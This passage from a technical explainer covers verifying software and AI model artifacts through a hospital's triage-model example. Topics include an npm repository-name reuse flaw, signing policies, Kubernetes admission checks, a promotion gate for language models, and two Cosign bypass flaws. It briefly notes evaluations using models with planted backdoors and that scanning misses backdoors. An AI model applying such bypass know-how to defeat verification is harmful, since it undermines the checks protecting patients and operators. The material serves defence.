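Even the tightest pattern consists of names, and the npm flaw that became public in October 2026 shows how names can fail. Bloom Security had reported it to GitHub, which owns npm, in June. An attack would have worked like this:

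1. A maintainer tells npm that a workflow in a certain GitHub repository may publish a package.
2. The maintainer later renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
3. An attacker creates a repository under the old name and adds a workflow with the same filename.
4. GitHub issues the workflow a genuine token, and npm accepts it and publishes the attacker's version.

Bloom tried the whole sequence on its own package and repositories. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads, according to Help Net Security. Nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw.

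GitHub's token already contained the repository's permanent number. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored this number only until the first successful release from that repository, which is a narrower error than some other reports describe. The risk therefore came from permissions that a maintainer had set up but never used. Under the new rule, according to npm, a permission expires unless the first release follows within two days. That release ties the permission to the permanent number, but until then npm still relies on the repository's name.

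A deployer makes the same mistake by keeping an old pattern after the organisation "example" renames itself, because whoever takes over the name can satisfy even the tight pattern. GitHub prevents reuse of the names of repositories that had more than 100 clones in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted. That might not protect the triage image, since thousands of servers could run it while hardly anyone clones its source code.

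The hospital should therefore also check that the certificate contains the correct repository ID, 81203344, and owner ID, 5521907. Cosign 2.6.2 has options for checking the workflow's name, branch or tag, repository, commit and trigger, but not these IDs, so a separate program has to check them. The provenance predicate also contains the repository ID, but that copy is weaker evidence because an attacker's workflow could write any number there.

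Combining names and numbers in one string can make it ambiguous. GitHub (2026) added the numbers to the subject field of its tokens, which cloud providers use to recognise workflows, in the form octocat-123456/my-repo-456789. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* explains that because names can contain hyphens and digits, an attacker with an account called octocat-123456 and a repository called my-repo-456789, still on the old format, would have had the same subject as the legitimate repository. GitHub prevented this by changing the separator to "@". Fulcio's certificates avoid the problem by storing the numbers in separate fields.

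### A policy for the triage image

With signers identified this way, the hospital can write its identity policy, the rule about which signers it accepts for which claims. A full policy for version 1.0 could be:

| Claim | Accepted signer | What the hospital requires | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image signature | release.yml at tag v1.0, with both permanent numbers | This image's digest | None while the team supports version 1.0 |
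| Build provenance | The shared build workflow, called from example/triage | Tag v1.0, a GitHub-hosted machine and no unfamiliar parameters | None while the team supports version 1.0 |
| SBOM | release.yml | A scan of the finished image, with a package URL for every package | None, because the image can't change |
| Vulnerability scan | The hospital's own scanner | No serious flaw, unless the team has explained in a VEX document why it does no harm | 7 days |
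| Evaluation score | release.yml | At least 915 of 1,000, the expected digests for weights, prompt and questions, and no failing result for this image | 90 days |
| The hospital's own test | The hospital's test workflow | At least 97 of 100 recent urgent messages recognised | 90 days, or until the prompt or precision changes |

The hospital accepts release.yml as the signer only for the three claims that the team's own workflow makes, and requires a different signer for each of the others. A compromised scanner could therefore hide a vulnerability but could not sign a release. The age limits differ because the component list of a fixed image stays correct, while the list of known vulnerabilities grows daily and a test score becomes outdated as patients' messages change.

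The minimum required for the team's score is low because the score is weak evidence. Its predicate gives the run number as 3. If each run used fresh questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 915 answers right in one or more of three runs about 17% of the time. The hospital relies mainly on its own test to make its decision.

The policy also needs answers for the days when something is missing:

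- **A required attestation is missing.** The hospital rejects the image and records that the evidence was absent, which is a different problem from a failed check.
- **The log is unreachable.** Verification continues, because the bundle contains the proof that the entry is in the log. Cosign's `--offline` option makes it rely on that proof alone. A bundle without a proof counts as missing evidence.
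- **The trusted root file has expired and no update arrives.** New images wait. Images that the hospital has already admitted may restart, or an outage at Sigstore could stop a working triage service when a server reboots.
- **The hospital urgently needs an image that fails.** Two named people can approve one digest for 24 hours, and the hospital logs the exception.

Without the last rule, staff would probably switch off the whole check in an emergency and forget to switch it back on.

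The rule against failing results works only if the verifier checks every attestation. GitHub's *gh attestation verify*, a command that checks attestations stored with GitHub, fetches at most 30 unless the user raises the limit, so it could miss an old failure in a project with many attestations. A mistake in a rule can also make it accept everything. In Rego, a rule that rejects scores below 915 never applies if its author misspells the name of the score field, because a comparison with a missing value has no result. The hospital should test each rule on a predicate that ought to fail.

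### Where to run the check

The earliest place to check attestations is the triage team's own CI. Help Net Security's *Chainloop* describes an open-source tool in which a security team writes a contract listing the evidence every build must produce. Chainloop evaluates the rules and writes the result into the attestation before signing it. This catches a build that has stopped producing an SBOM before a customer asks for one. The check is of little use to the hospital unless the hospital trusts the team's result.

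The hospital can first verify the triage image when copying it into its own registry. A job can check the image, then copy it and its attestations by digest. If the servers can download only from that registry, most checking happens once. But anyone who can write to the registry can skip the job and upload an image directly.

Kubernetes can also block a program later, at admission control, just before starting it. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* validates signatures and attestations at this stage and applies CUE or Rego rules. Kyverno does similar checks with a policy type for images. Both can miss images, depending on their settings. Administrators turn on Sigstore's controller for one namespace (a section of the cluster) at a time, so a new namespace may have no protection. A Kyverno policy lists the images it covers, and one for `ghcr.io/*` ignores images from any other registry.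 A final rule that rejects every image without a matching policy prevents this.

Admission control does not see weights that the server downloads after starting, so the start-up script has to check those itself.

At each of these points, what was checked can change before it is used. The simplest case is a tag that is moved to another image. GitLab's example job verifies an image by tag, even though the same documentation recommends signing the digest. A later job that downloads the image by that tag may get a different one. Sigstore's controller and Kyverno replace the tag with the digest they checked, so the cluster runs that image even if the tag later moves. Weights on a shared drive have no such protection unless the drive is read-only to everyone but the job that verified them.

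The longer gap comes while the program is running, because Kubernetes checks the triage image when it starts a container and may not check it again for half a year. If the team withdraws version 1.0 in the meantime, the container keeps running, so the hospital should compare the digests of its running images with its blocklist every day.

### Passing on a verdict

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group of 20, each with its own cluster. Every cluster could repeat all the checks, but each would then need the full policy and access to all the attestations. SLSA points out that few organisations can do this for every dependency, and recommends verification summaries, in which one trusted verifier runs all the checks and signs the result for the others.

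For the triage image, the summary's predicate could look like this, with shortened addresses and digests:

```json
{
  "verifier": { "id": "hospital-group/image-checks" },
  "timeVerified": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z",
  "resourceUri": "registry.example.org/triage:v1.0",
  "policy": { "uri": "hospital-group/triage-policy",
              "digest": { "sha256": "6bd0f4...83a1" } },
  "verificationResult": "PASSED",
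  "verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3", "URGENT_TEST_PASSED"],
  "dependencyLevels": { "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3": 12,
                        "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_0": 85 }
}
```

The verifier can add its own labels to the levels if they don't begin with "SLSA_", so the group can use one to report its test of urgent messages. The last field counts the image's dependencies at each level. In this example, 85 of the 97 have no usable provenance. If the field is absent, the verifier makes no claim about the dependencies.

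A cluster has to check the contents of a verification summary as well as its signature. The summary can record a result of "FAILED", so a rule that requires only a signed summary would admit an image that the verifier had rejected. The digest and resource name in the summary must match the image the cluster is about to run. SLSA also requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, since otherwise any accepted signer could put another verifier's name in the verifier field.

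Summaries let a supplier keep its build process confidential, because the customer needs only the verdict. But if someone fools or takes over the central verifier, all 20 hospitals admit the bad image. A summary also stays valid after the verifier learns something new, so clusters should accept only recent ones. With a 24-hour limit, the group can withdraw an image within a day by not renewing its summary, even if an attacker can delete attestations from the registry.

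### A promotion gate for language models

For models, the same idea is called a promotion gate, a check that every artifact must pass before it moves into a more trusted environment. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes one for training, fine-tuning and deployment. It expects two sets of signed claims about each artifact. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run record. Release claims cover the artifact's digest, its file format, any code inside it, scan results, basic tests and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

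The gate first enforces the format rules and safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and provenance and scans the files. It can also use reports from tools that monitored the model loading in isolation. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. An admitted model still runs with few permissions and limited network access, in case the gate was wrong to admit it.

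The worked example is an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists fixes the supplier could make, such as converting the file to a safe format or signing it. If a trial load shows unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

The four-page position paper by Tan and colleagues, from March 2026, contains a plan for an evaluation but no results. The plan covers a hijacked package, malicious model files collected from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. The main measure is the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires, so a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%. The plan also includes measuring false alarms on harmless files, which may determine whether the gate is usable. Few publishers besides NVIDIA and IBM sign their open models, so a gate that treats a missing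 signature as insufficient evidence would quarantine most of what people download. Tan and colleagues also concede that scanning can't reliably find backdoors.

Two other sources offer a little evidence. In Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's trial, a gate that compared signers and digests caught far more faults than one that checked only for signed, passing results. In October, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell presented a working pipeline that promotes only models with the right attestations and detects skipped or misordered stages. Their talk's abstract gives no figures.

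### When the verifier is wrong

These checks all depend on the verification software working correctly. Two flaws in Cosign in 2026 show how it can fail, and one required much more of an attacker than the other.

The first, from January, was in step 3 of Cosign's checks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that Cosign confirmed that a Rekor entry was genuine but could fail to compare it with the file's digest, the signature and the key, so it could accept any genuine entry. An attacker who had stolen a signing identity could sign a malicious image and attach an unrelated log entry. The identity's owner would then find no record of the signature in the log, so the flaw disabled the monitoring that is supposed to expose stolen tokens. With default settings, it affected Cosign 2 but not Cosign 3. The developers had fixed the same error before, but a later reorganisation of the code brought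 it back. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 contain the fix, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*.

The second flaw was worse because the attacker needed no stolen identity. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* describes how Cosign verified ordinary files with the older bundle format. If the certificate field did not contain a valid certificate, Cosign tried to read it as a plain public key and, if that succeeded, skipped the certificate and identity checks. An attacker could therefore sign a malicious file with a newly generated key and put the public key in the bundle, and Cosign would print "Verified OK" whatever identity the user required. If the user had supplied a trusted key, the attacker's key replaced it.

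This flaw did not affect container images or bundles in the new format, but it did affect the commands that teams rely on when they publish an evaluation report or model archive as an ordinary file. Using Cosign 3 did not prevent the attack. According to NewReleases' *sigstore/cosign v2.6.5*, version 3.1 detects which format it has received, so the attacker could choose the old one. Versions 3.1.3 and 2.6.5 fix the flaw.

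Together with the skipped check of predicate types and the Ed25519 flaw in Sigstore's libraries, this makes at least four ways in one year to get a false "verified". The errors did not show up in ordinary use because genuine files still passed. The hospital can look for such errors by keeping a small collection of bad examples and confirming after every update that its verifier rejects them all. These could include an image signed by the wrong workflow, a genuine attestation about another image, a bundle with an unrelated log entry and an old-format bundle with a bare key.

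### How many people check

No registry seems to publish the share of image or model downloads that users verify. Measuring it would be hard, because a request for a signature doesn't show whether the client then checked it. People need the model-signing library, or something built on it, to make or verify OMS signatures on models, so the library's low download count suggests that few people verify them.

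There is better evidence about what software package managers do by default. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, a study for Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, assuming that an attacker controlled the public package servers but not any private signing keys. Each package manager ran in a container whose network traffic passed through a program that inserted malicious code into the downloads. The attack counted as successful if a sample project then ran that code. Ryan used the default commands, with and without a lockfile (a file that records the exact versions of a project's dependencies, often with digests).

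| Protection against altered downloads | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Checks every download | 2: Go and vcpkg |
| Checks if the project has a lockfile | 9, including npm, Cargo, Poetry and uv |
| Checks with a lockfile and extra steps | 5, including pip and Conda |
| No check with a lockfile, or no lockfile | 9, including Maven and Composer |

Ryan writes that signatures are common but verification is not. Only Go verified signatures by default. Six others could do so after some configuration, nine lacked some or all of the code needed, and the remaining nine had no signatures to verify.

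These results don't cover attacks through a maintainer's account, where the server delivers exactly what the attacker published, but they do apply to the Python packages inside the triage image. PyPI stores attestations, but pip, Poetry and uv are among the nine package managers that lack all or part of the code to check them. Even if LiteLLM had published attestations before its compromise in March, a plain `pip install` would still have installed the malicious version.
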